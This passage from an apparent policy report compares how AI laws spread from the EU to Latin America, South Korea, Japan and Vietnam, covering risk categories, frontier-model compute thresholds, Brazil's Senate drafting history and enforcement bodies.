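Frontier safety laws are an exception to the low average. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same scope, definitions and central duties, and interprets this as intentional coordination. Illinois added a requirement for independent audits in July 2026. Three laws hardly affect an average over hundreds of bills on deepfakes, schools and task forces, so that average is a poor guide to how frontier safety rules spread.

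Legislatures with fewer resources may also copy more wording. Gray and co-authors (2018) compared the texts of 12 policies that spread among American states between 1982 and 2014, and found that less professional legislatures copied more from earlier adopters. Many Latin American legislatures have small staffs, so they may copy more than the average American state legislature.

### What the Latin American bills contain

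The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group on data policy, compared leading proposals from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico with Peru's law and the draft decree for carrying it out. All six countries sorted AI by risk, and the comparison sees at least some influence from the EU in all of them. The details differ much more:

- Brazil's bill gives people a right to an explanation of high-risk decisions and requires an algorithmic impact assessment.
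- Argentina's makes developers and users register every AI system, whatever its risk, and describe how its algorithm works.
- Colombia's requires a register only for high-risk systems, along with an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights.
- Chile's makes companies manage the risks of a high-risk system throughout its life.
- Peru's draft decree lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and school admissions, much as the EU does.

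Mexico's bill shows that AI laws can share terms but differ in substance. It defines "unacceptable" risk but doesn't explicitly ban systems that pose it. It also appears to reserve high-risk systems for public security bodies and the armed forces. This is nearly the opposite of the category's purpose in the EU, where many police uses face stricter control.

The choice of proposals probably makes the region look more uniform than it is. Colombia had three AI bills under review and Mexico had two, and each country had already shelved at least four. The Future of Privacy Forum chose bills partly because they resembled more advanced proposals in the region, so some of the similarity among them comes from how they were selected.

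*Latin America and the Caribbean*, by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, covers more documents in less detail. Of 80 laws, bills and strategies, 48 addressed transparency and accountability, 43 data protection, 39 discrimination and 24 manipulated content. These counts show which subjects interest governments, but not what the documents require anyone to do. CNTI notes that some of the 39 documents on discrimination don't address it meaningfully.

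CNTI also found risk categories that probably came from the EU in proposals from seven countries: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Paraguay. Together with the other comparison, that makes ten countries, about half of Latin America. But the two national laws CNTI found already in force, in Peru and El Salvador, mainly encouraged investment and innovation and contained little about penalties.

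### Does the AI Act have copycats?

An undated CEPA article argues that the EU's AI Act, unlike its privacy law, is inspiring few other countries. CEPA names Peru, Canada and Brazil as exceptions, but considers their frameworks either weakly enforced or unfinished. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand preferred lighter rules, which CEPA attributes partly to the Act's complexity and to the cost of complying before a product goes on sale.

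The claim that Latin America follows the EU and the claim that hardly anyone does can both be defended, depending on what counts as following. The six countries in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison give very different totals:

| What counts as following the EU | Countries out of six |
|---|---|
| A bill, law or draft decree with levels of risk | 6 |
| An explicit ban on systems at the highest level | 5 (all but Mexico) |
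| A required assessment of algorithmic or rights impacts | 2 (Brazil and Colombia) |
| A national AI law already in force | 1 (Peru) |

Counting bills instead of laws doesn't fully explain the dispute, since CEPA counted bills in Canada and Brazil. It seems to have looked mainly at larger or richer economies and doesn't mention Chile's or Colombia's bills. The two regional comparisons are therefore better evidence on Latin America. CEPA was more accurate about binding duties outside Europe, which were very rare when the article appeared.

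A count of AI bills can overstate how much regulation they contain. Langehennig and Roney (2026) classified 3,124 AI bills from American states and found that one in four was purely procedural, creating task forces, studies or reports but no substantive policy.

South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's more in its wording than in the duties it imposes. The law, in effect since 22 January 2026 according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, regulates "high-impact" AI. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes student assessment among the high-impact uses. The EU's high-risk list includes it too, and a study that compared the two lists would find a close resemblance. But CEPA points out that the Korean law has no outright bans or compulsory outside audits, and caps fines at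 30 million won (about €21,000). The EU's fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* also reports that the Korean government said no domestic service yet counted as high-impact.

Vietnam's law weakens CEPA's claim, though it copies the EU's AI Act only in part. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that many of the law's concepts came directly from the AI Act. VietNamNet reported that a draft the government presented in November 2025 had four levels of risk, including "unacceptable". According to the firm Viet An Law, the law that passed three weeks later has only three levels, plus a list of prohibited acts. Some of those acts, such as removing a required label, are breaches of the law's own rules rather than uses of AI that the EU bans.

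### Which texts contain frontier safety rules

Most of these comparisons concern application rules, and the table also covers frontier safety rules. The Latin American rows are based mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum and CNTI, the Vietnamese row on the law firms, and the Korean row on Cooley and CEPA. "None described" means that these accounts mention no such rules. The accounts mostly concern other subjects, so the text itself may still contain some.

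| Law or bill | Status | Application rules | Frontier safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted; high-risk duties postponed | Bans, high-risk duties, labels | Testing, risk mitigation, incident reports |
| South Korea | Enacted | Duties for high-impact uses, labels | Risk management for models above a compute threshold |
| Vietnam | Enacted | Three risk levels, prohibited acts | None described |
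| Japan | Enacted | No binding duties on companies | No binding duties on companies |
| Peru | Law and decree in force | Banned and high-risk uses | None described |
| El Salvador | Enacted | Mainly promotion of AI | None described |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Enacted | Outside their scope | Transparency and incident reports; audits in Illinois |
| Brazil | Bill, passed by the Senate in 2024 | Bans, high-risk duties, individual rights | Some duties for general-purpose systems |
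| Chile | Bill | Bans, high-risk duties, notice | None described |
| Colombia | Bill | Bans, impact assessment, register | None described |
| Argentina | Bill | Bans, prior assessment, register | None described |
| Mexico | Bill | Risk levels without an explicit ban | None described |

Application rules have spread much further than frontier safety rules. Outside the EU and the three American states, only South Korea has clearly enacted frontier safety rules. Cooley reports that South Korea's safety duties begin at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not be subject to the Korean duties. According to the legal publisher Chambers, a draft of the Korean decree also required a model to meet other criteria, so reaching the computation threshold alone might not trigger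 the duties.

South Korea and the EU both have a compute threshold, although Asia News Network presents it as what distinguishes South Korea from the EU, which it describes as regulating uses. Its comparison omits the chapter that contains the EU's threshold. South Korea is closer to the EU than most of Latin America is on frontier safety rules, but further away on banned uses. A study that coded only one of these kinds of rule would therefore get the order of these countries' closeness to the EU wrong for the other.

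The Brazilian Senate's AI bill resembles the EU's law more in its wording than in the duty it imposes. It requires developers of general-purpose systems with "systemic risk" to document their tests before release, but it defines that risk mainly as harm to fundamental rights and sets no compute threshold. A program that matched phrases would therefore probably exaggerate how much Brazil had borrowed.

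The other Latin American bills contain almost no frontier safety rules, perhaps partly because of which version of the AI Act their drafters read. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so drafters who started from it had none to copy. Researchers could test this by comparing each bill with successive Spanish or Portuguese versions of the Act. If a bill repeats wording that the EU later changed, its drafters probably worked from the earlier text or from another bill based on it.

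## How AI bills were written in Latin America

Brazil has the best-documented AI bill in Latin America. The Senate published the hearings, submissions and minutes of the commission that drafted it, so anyone can check what the drafters read, how they defended their choices and whose wording they kept. Peru, Chile, El Salvador and Costa Rica have fewer records, and Argentina's government has mostly explained why it doesn't want a law.

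### Brazil's commission of jurists

In 2021 Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed a short AI bill that consisted mainly of principles. In February 2022 the Senate set up a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement for that bill and two Senate bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of the country's highest courts, chaired the commission. Its rapporteur, the member who presents the text, was the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes. Another member, Danilo Doneda, had helped write Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD.

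The commission heard more than 50 experts in April and May 2022 and received over 100 written submissions, according to the minutes of the meeting that approved the draft (Senado Federal, *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). It also held an international seminar in June, where a speaker explained the GDPR and the EU's proposals on AI (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). The jurists approved their text unanimously on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

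*Relatório Final* (Senado Federal, 2022) says in its explanatory memorandum that the proposal was not a legal transplant and should not be one, because Brazil had its own political, economic and social circumstances. Several seminar speakers had warned the drafters about legal transplants. The memorandum gives structural racism as an example of Brazil's circumstances, and the drafters took definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from an Inter-American convention. But the memorandum also explains that impact assessments got a whole section because they were prominent in American and European regulation.

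The draft contains strong evidence of copying. Brazilian statutes use the term *pessoa natural* for an individual, and so does most of the draft. But two items in its list of high-risk uses have *pessoas singulares*, the term used in Portugal and by the EU's translators. The item on employment repeats the EU's name for that category, including *acesso ao emprego por conta própria* (access to self-employment). Whoever wrote the list almost certainly had the Portuguese version of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

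| Provision | EU proposal, 2021 | Brazilian draft, 2022 | Final EU Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for public authorities | Banned for everyone |
| Police software that searches large datasets for hidden patterns | High-risk | High-risk | Not listed |
| Live face recognition to pursue suspects | Listed crimes with maximum sentences of at least three years | Crimes with maximum sentences above two years, and only under a specific federal law | Listed crimes with maximum sentences of at least four years |
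| Rights of people affected | Almost none | A full chapter, including explanation and human review | A limited right to an explanation |
| Compensation for harm | None | Strict liability for high-risk systems | None |

The first two rows show that the Brazilian draft kept parts of a European text that the EU later changed. The last two show that the jurists were right to deny that they had simply transplanted the European proposal, since they added rights and liability rules that it lacked. They also adapted some vocabulary. Mendes told the commission that they had avoided the word "user" for companies that deploy AI because Brazilians take *usuário* to mean a consumer.

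The jurists studied foreign law, and their report includes a survey of AI regulators in 31 OECD countries. But no country had results from a risk-based AI law in 2022, so the jurists could learn how such laws were designed but not whether they worked. Mendes defended risk levels on the grounds that all the regulation then under way elsewhere included them. The memorandum also justifies the section on impact assessments by pointing to what other countries were doing. The evidence therefore best supports emulation, combined with careful adaptation. Neither the memorandum nor the minutes mention a foreign demand or a promised reward, so there is no sign of coercion at this stage.

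Domestic politics may explain why the jurists started over. According to a critical article on the news site RedeGN, they gave no reason for discarding the Chamber's bill, which some had accused of serving the big technology companies. The article suggests that the cause may have been rivalry between the two houses or hostility to those companies. Either would explain why the Senate wanted a new text, but not why that text looked European.

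### What the Senate weakened

Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' draft in May 2023 as bill 2338/2023. A temporary committee took it over, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The official record of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists five speakers at a September 2024 committee hearing on self-regulation. Two came from Washington organisations with ties to the technology industry, and a third represented Brazil's National Confederation of Industry (CNI). Ronaldo Lemos, who had proposed the Marco Civil, also spoke.

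Senators submitted 198 amendments to the committee, of which Gomes accepted 27 in full and more than 50 in part. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the committee's last meeting, records his reasons. The jurists' draft had required developers to assess the risk level of every system before releasing it. Gomes made this a recommended practice for most systems, citing economic freedom, and cut what he considered excessive requirements for impact assessments. The Senate text also drops the jurists' strict liability for high-risk AI and mostly leaves compensation to the existing consumer and civil codes.

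The most disputed deletion was a category that classed some of internet platforms' AI systems as high-risk, including those that recommend content on a large scale. Gomes removed it from an earlier version of the Senate's text because he considered it too vague and a possible threat to free expression. For similar reasons, he stopped regulators from adding new high-risk uses on the grounds of harm to the democratic process or the integrity of information. In 2023 the European Parliament had also wanted to class the recommendation systems of very large platforms as high-risk, but the final AI Act left them out. The deletion weakened the Brazilian bill but brought it closer to the European law.

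The committee rejected some attempts to weaken the bill, including an amendment to remove the limits on live biometric identification in public places. It also kept a duty to pay copyright holders whose works are used to train AI, although one senator had proposed leaving copyright out of the bill. The committee added an explicit ban on systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material.

Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the committee approved the text after a deal between the parties. Days earlier, it had listed the CNI, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. At the final committee meeting, Gomes thanked the banks' federation and São Paulo's industry federation for their support and said the CNI had moved towards the text. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported the November version despite what it called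 setbacks for workers' rights, and warned about industry pressure. Data Privacy Brasil is not neutral, since one of its founders, Bruno Bioni, was on the jurists' commission. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, with only four senators recorded against it.

Most of these changes look like ordinary domestic bargaining, although some of the companies involved were foreign. There is less evidence of competition for investment. Gomes even rejected a proposal for free-trade zones for AI data centres because tax-free imports might hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

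### General-purpose models

The jurists' draft barely covered general-purpose AI beyond requiring developers to include a system's intended uses in their initial risk assessment. By the time the Senate committee revised the text in 2024, ChatGPT was famous and the EU had agreed on its own chapter about general-purpose models.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, helped bring wording from the newer foreign texts into the bill. In proposals to the committee, ANPD (2024) recommended adding "content" to the list of things an AI system can produce, because the updated OECD definition and the EU's AI Act both included it. This is better evidence of influence than similar definitions alone, since the agency named its sources. It also fits Levi-Faur and Jordana's finding that reforms spread between countries within the same sector.

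The Brazilian bill shares the term "systemic risk" with the EU's AI Act, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing. The Senate's commission of jurists had already listed the prevention of systemic risks among its principles in 2022, before the EU's Act had a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Senate may have borrowed the category from the EU but taken the term from the jurists' text.

According to a slide summary by Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, developers of generative AI must make an initial risk assessment. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also describe it, document its risks and summarize its training data. In its last meeting, the Senate committee rejected four amendments that would have limited the duties for general-purpose and generative AI. The committee had softened the rules on AI applications much more, perhaps because those rules affect Brazilian banks, hospitals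 and shops, while most developers of large models are abroad.

These duties mainly produce documents written by the developer. Someone in the government would have to read them critically, and preferably check them against independent tests. The Senate gave more thought to which agencies would supervise AI than to how those agencies would learn to do this.

### Choosing a Brazilian regulator

Mendes argued in 2022 that the law needed a central authority because somebody had to receive the impact assessments and update the list of high-risk uses. But the jurists left the choice of authority to the president. The Senate text creates a national system for regulating and governing AI (the SIA), coordinated by the ANPD. Regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, so a bank that scores loan applicants would answer to the central bank. The ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator,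 which might include recruitment. Employers' confederations asked for seats in the SIA, but Gomes refused because it was meant to coordinate public bodies.

In a technical note, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) asks how the ANPD's "residual" role can be reconciled with its power to set general rules that the sector regulators must respect. If the central bank and the ANPD disagreed about how to test a credit model for bias, the answer would determine which of them a commercial bank had to obey.

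In December 2025, Brazil's government sent Congress a separate bill to create the system. Marques Junior (2025), of the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces the bill and notes that it changes what the main bill provides. The new version also adds "development" before "regulation" in the system's name. The government probably sent a separate bill because the constitution allows only the executive to propose such bodies, a rule President Temer invoked against Congress's data protection regulator in 2018. Although the jurists researched 31 countries, Brazil's constitution and existing agencies seem to have shaped this part of the reform most.

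### The postponed vote

The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, and a special committee held further hearings that year. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished the new text, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still needed to talk to the Senate. An agreement mattered because any changes by the deputies would send the bill back to the Senate.

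In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October general election, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The article said that companies meanwhile had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI in campaigns. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still promoting the bill in late August, while running for re-election. On 5 November, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still described the bill as being before the Chamber.

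The bill can still pass after the election, because under the Chamber's rules bills from the Senate carry over to the new legislature in February 2027. Special committees do not carry over, so the new Chamber may have to choose another rapporteur. Some of the bill's content could also pass separately. In June a Chamber committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

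The Brazilian delay and the EU's both came in mid-2026, but all the reasons Motta gave were domestic.

### Peru's promotional law and its stricter decree

Peru's short law promoting AI, from July 2023, came before the final version of the EU's AI Act. It defines AI as an emerging general-purpose technology with the potential to improve well-being, contribute to sustainable economic activity, raise productivity and help with global challenges. This definition would not help a judge decide whether a credit-scoring program counts as AI. The wording comes almost entirely from the preamble to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, where the OECD explains why AI matters. The OECD defines AI elsewhere in the document.

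Peru had endorsed the recommendation in 2019 and began negotiating OECD membership in 2022. Membership is a reward, so the softer form of coercion may have played a part. But the OECD doesn't require candidates to copy its preambles into their statutes, and using a respected organisation's language where it has no legal function looks much more like emulation.

The law did include a principle of "risk-based security standards", and the officials who wrote the implementing decree built a much more European system on it. They published two drafts for comment in 2024, and the final decree followed in September 2025. It bans certain uses, such as manipulating people's decisions, and sets duties for high-risk ones, such as hiring. It also bans autonomous lethal systems in civilian life, which the EU's AI Act does not.

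Congress and the officials thus drew on different foreign sources for the same policy. The decree also supports emulation as an explanation, because Peru adopted its version of the EU's high-risk duties before the EU's own had begun to apply. Competition is a poor explanation, since a government worried about losing investors would probably not have added duties to a law that imposed almost none. The EU also had no adequacy decision for AI to offer Peru in return for adopting them.

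### Chile's bill without prior approval

Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024. Government bills in Chile open with a presidential message explaining them, and President Gabriel Boric's message cites both the EU's Act and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Like the EU's Act, the bill sorts AI uses by level of risk, with banned uses at the top. UNESCO had assessed Chile's readiness for AI the year before, and it announced the bill as a response to its recommendations. The president's own message supports that claim.

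The readiness assessment was serious research, but it isn't evidence of learning because it examined Chile's own institutions and needs, not the results of laws elsewhere. The record again supports emulation, with UNESCO and the EU as the respected models.

Chile's government left out one of the more expensive parts of the European system. In the EU, makers of high-risk AI must complete a conformity assessment before selling it, and some need an outside body to do this. The Chilean bill lets companies classify their own systems and has no approval stage before sale. The science minister at the time, Aisén Etcheverry, presented this as a way to protect people without holding back innovation. Concern about costs may reflect competition for investment, but a small country with few auditors would have had good reason to drop the requirement anyway.

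The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate, but it has not yet become law. Boric left office in March 2026, and the government of his conservative successor, José Antonio Kast, now decides which bills Congress must treat as urgent. The bill still needs a domestic sponsor, even with support from the EU and UNESCO.

### El Salvador's law for investors

El Salvador passed an AI law in early 2025 with a very different purpose, which its title gives as promoting artificial intelligence and technologies. The law creates a national AI agency and provides for places where companies can experiment under lighter rules. Officials advertised it abroad as protection for developers, including those who release open models and fear liability for what other people do with them.

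El Salvador's AI law followed President Nayib Bukele's pattern of offering foreign companies legal advantages they would struggle to find elsewhere. The country made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, and in 2023 it exempted technology companies from several taxes for 15 years. Bukele's party held 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature, so it hardly needed to bargain with opponents, and the bill did not go through a long public drafting process like Brazil's.

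Competition is the best of the four explanations for El Salvador's law, based mainly on the law's title and how officials promoted it. The evidence would be stronger if a minister had named a rival or a company had threatened to go elsewhere. Without that, the law may be industrial policy that El Salvador would have adopted regardless of what other countries did. It certainly isn't a copy of the EU's AI Act, although Europe's reputation for strictness makes a promise of light rules more valuable.

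### Argentina's decision not to regulate

Argentina first moved toward the European approach. In June 2023, under President Alberto Fernández, the government issued non-binding recommendations for "trustworthy" AI, a term the EU often uses. Members of Congress have since introduced many bills, including the one the Future of Privacy Forum analyzed, which has a universal register. President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, instead invited technology companies to Argentina, saying it would not burden them with rules.

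In 2024 Demian Reidel, then chief economic adviser to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that heavy regulation was driving AI out of Europe and might do the same in the United States, and that Argentina could become the world's fourth AI centre. This is a case of diffusion even though Argentina copied nothing, because Europe's decision to regulate AI gave the Argentine government a new reason not to.

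Reidel gave the clearest statement of competition in any of these six countries by naming the places from which Argentina hoped to attract companies. But his argument only partly fits the theory, because Simmons and colleagues expected governments to watch their economic equals. For Argentina, those would be Brazil or Chile more than the United States.

The argument also relies on Europe's results, as learning would, but the AI Act had not entered into force when Reidel began making it. Europe's shortage of leading AI companies was much older, and investment, energy prices and the size of its technology sector are at least as plausible as causes. The claim isn't absurd, because companies may have reacted to the Act in advance or to earlier laws such as the GDPR, but it resembles the mistake that officials made about Chile's pension funds.

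Argentina's choice could also influence its neighbours. If a large AI company invests there, governments in the region may credit the lack of regulation, even if cheap land, gas or tax incentives for large projects mattered more.

### A Costa Rican bill by ChatGPT

In May 2023 the Costa Rican legislator Vanessa Castro introduced an AI bill that ChatGPT had written. Her team had asked the chatbot to think like a lawyer and write a bill that fitted the country's constitution. The bill proposed a new regulator and principles already common in international documents, such as accountability, explainability and the prevention of bias. Other bills have followed, but Costa Rica still has no general AI law.

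None of the four mechanisms describes this very well. Castro chose the tool, partly to show what it could do, but nobody chose the foreign sources. A language model tends to reproduce the ideas that appear most often in its training data, so its drafts probably draw more on famous texts and those available in English. This resembles the availability shortcut that Weyland found among pension reformers, except that the drafter can't identify which examples shaped the draft.

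Castro was open about using ChatGPT. If other legislators use chatbots without saying so, researchers will find it harder to tell why two bills are similar, because drafters who have never read each other's work could get nearly the same article from the same model. Hearings and memoranda would then be even more important as evidence, provided that chatbots did not write them too.

### Who would enforce these texts

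The quality of a law's wording is a poor guide to whether anyone can enforce it. Peru and El Salvador have AI laws, but neither has an independent regulator for them. Brazil has no AI law, though it does have a regulator with some experience.

| Country | Status | Body in charge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill in the Chamber | ANPD, with sector regulators | No statute yet, and unclear boundaries between agencies |
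| Peru | Law and decree in force | Digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office | No AI penalties in the law |
| Chile | Bill in Congress | Future data protection agency | The agency isn't operating yet |
| El Salvador | Law in force | National AI agency | It promotes the industry it oversees |
| Argentina | No general AI law | None | Only existing law, such as data protection, applies |
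| Costa Rica | Bills | None | No general law |

Peru's digital secretariat can issue guidance and coordinate ministries, and it may improve how the government uses AI. It will have more trouble disciplining private companies. The 2023 law sets no penalties, so a company fined under the decree could argue that Congress never authorized the fine. Consumer and data protection authorities can still act under their own laws, so the decree may matter most as a description of careful conduct.

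Chile's AI bill would depend on the data protection agency whose opening Congress has just delayed. If the bill passed now, the same few specialists would have to set up two complicated regimes at once, one for data protection and one for AI. Brazil is better placed because the ANPD already enforces the LGPD, but that law covers personal data. Judging whether a developer has properly tested a powerful model would require different staff, and none of the six countries has a public body with much experience in this.

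## How AI laws were written in Asia and Africa

South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed general AI laws between December 2024 and December 2025. Like most drafters in Latin America, who started from the EU's AI Act, they used European categories before anyone had results from that law. But they borrowed from more places, including California, Canada and Russia, and South Korea put binding duties on frontier models, which most Latin American drafters wrote little about. Japan studied the same foreign laws and imposed almost no duties on companies. African governments have so far produced more strategies than laws.

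### South Korea's sources

South Korea's government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, and parliament passed one five years later. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which also regulates telephone companies, managed the drafting. Its leaders asked experts for advice as soon as the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the law professor Sangchul Park recommended against copying the act.

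*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives two reasons why they followed the EU anyway. A single law covering every industry would give the ministry authority over a technology that other ministries also wanted to regulate. The ministry also needed the support of progressive legislators and civil society groups, who wanted a European-style law with outright bans.

Those groups had already helped stop an earlier version of the law. The ministry wanted the law to let companies release AI first and face regulation later. A parliamentary subcommittee approved a combined bill in February 2023, but activists and the National Human Rights Commission objected to this principle, and the bill lapsed in 2024. The next parliament removed the principle, merged nineteen bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024. The chairman of the judiciary committee had urged colleagues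 to pass the law first and fix any gaps by amendment.

The final text of the Korean law had at least three foreign sources. Its general design, with extra duties for uses that could do more harm, came from the EU, and the term "high-impact" came from Canada's AI bill. The duties on frontier models follow the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and draw partly on SB 1047, a Californian bill. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 three months before the Korean vote, and the Canadian bill lapsed eleven days after it. The EU's high-risk rules weren't yet in force either, so the Koreans had no results from any of them to learn from. Emulation is therefore a better explanation than learning, although the ministry also had a domestic motive, its wish for more authority.

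Park is a critic of the law and helped draft proposed amendments to it, so the account of the ministry's motives needs more caution than the dates and documents.

### What South Korea left out

Korea's drafters left out the EU's bans, outside audits and large fines, as well as a firm duty to assess a system's impact. Companies need only "endeavour" to do an assessment, though public bodies must give priority to products that have been through one. Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, in *Korea's New AI Law*, note that the 30 million won fine covers only three offences: failing to tell users that a product runs on AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A frontier developer that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only if it also disobeys an order.

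Lee-Makiyama and colleagues conclude that the Korean law resembles the EU's Act only superficially and is closer to American executive orders promoting AI. Its duties are indeed much lighter than the EU's, but a government can borrow a design and then weaken it, and Park's drafting history is better evidence of where the design came from. The ministry also promises to revise its guideline on impact assessments once the EU publishes its own template, so that the two will be compatible.

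American companies may have influenced what the ministry left out. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sent the government detailed comments in 2021 and 2025. In 2025, it asked the ministry not to require outside certification. Park reports that the government considered such views carefully because of the alliance with the United States and the risk of a trade dispute, but doesn't link any deletion to a specific request.

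### Whom the Korean law protects

Korea's rules diverged most from the EU's after the vote, when the ministry wrote the decree and guidelines. Suppose a developer builds a program that selects job applicants, a startup resells it, and a company uses it to reject someone. Under the EU's Act, both the developer and the hiring company will have duties that protect the applicant. The Korean statute mostly protects "users", and the ministry's guidelines count the hiring company as a user. The developer and the startup must therefore protect the hiring company, but the applicant gets little protection beyond the impact assessment, which companies only have to try to carry out.

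Park's explanation is that the ministry wanted to spare ordinary businesses without going back to parliament, and that a telecoms regulator is used to protecting a network's customers. The guidelines also recommend considering the people a system affects, which adds to the confusion, and they don't bind the courts. They also limit the hiring category to fully automated decisions, so a company can largely avoid it by having a manager make the final choice.

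The presidential council on AI strategy has told the ministry to amend the law to protect "affected persons". According to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, a lawyer at a public event in Seoul in November 2026 still complained that it was unclear who had which duties, and that victims had no adequate remedy when an AI agent caused an accident.

### Duties on the most powerful models

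Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to report the results to the minister. The law leaves the threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 training operations. That figure appears to come from American policy, because both California's bill SB 1047 and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used it. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, which Article 32 does not.

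The final decree adds two conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be capable of broadly and significantly affecting life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore argue that an older model no longer qualifies once newer ones overtake it, even if it is as dangerous as before.

No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote in early 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 had used 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about 3.8 × 10^26, so in practice the duty applied only to foreign companies. Park also doubts that training computation is still a good measure, because newer models gain much of their ability from computation done while they answer.

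### The first year of enforcement

A month before South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, the ministry refused to suspend the law's duties but promised to enforce them flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). For at least a year, it is generally postponing investigations and fines except in serious cases, such as a death or a human rights violation, according to the International Trade Administration. The first year will therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the penalties work.

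Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, cites a December 2025 survey in which 98 percent of 101 Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply. Lee recommends phasing in enforcement with higher fines instead of extending the reprieve. Kim Si-so (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government for an extension in December 2026, the month before the reprieve was due to end, because the detailed criteria were still unsettled.

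The parts of the law that promote AI have moved faster. Amendments that took effect in July require public bodies to consider AI products first when purchasing, and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won next year on AI performance and infrastructure, but less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, according to Park Jong-jin's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026).

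### Japan's promotion law

Japan considered binding rules for frontier models before deciding against them. In February 2024, a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law that would let the state designate developers of the most powerful models and require them to test for risks and report to the government. The duties resembled the voluntary commitments American companies made to the Biden White House in 2023.

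The law parliament passed in May 2025 contains none of those duties. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, requires a national AI plan and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. A company that ignores the guidance mainly risks damage to its reputation.

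Japan modelled its AI law largely on its own practice, since its ministries had issued voluntary AI guidelines for years. A government study group reviewed foreign approaches and recommended relying on existing law where possible. Officials said they wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, which suggests that competition with other countries influenced the law. But they were also worried that Japanese companies and households were using little AI, which would have been a reason to prefer a light law whatever other countries did.

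Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, groups the Korean law with Japan's bill because both focused on innovation and avoided the EU's stricter requirements. The comparison is fair in terms of the size of the burden, but the Korean minister can order a company to suspend a service, a power that Japan's law does not give its government.

### Vietnam's law in under four months

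Vietnam wrote its AI law much faster than South Korea did. In June 2025 it passed a law on the digital technology industry that included a few provisions on AI. The government asked the Ministry of Science and Technology for a separate AI law in late August, and the ministry published a draft about a month later, according to IAPP's *Vietnam's draft AI law*. The National Assembly passed the AI law on 10 December. The earlier provisions took effect in January 2026, and the new law replaced them in March.

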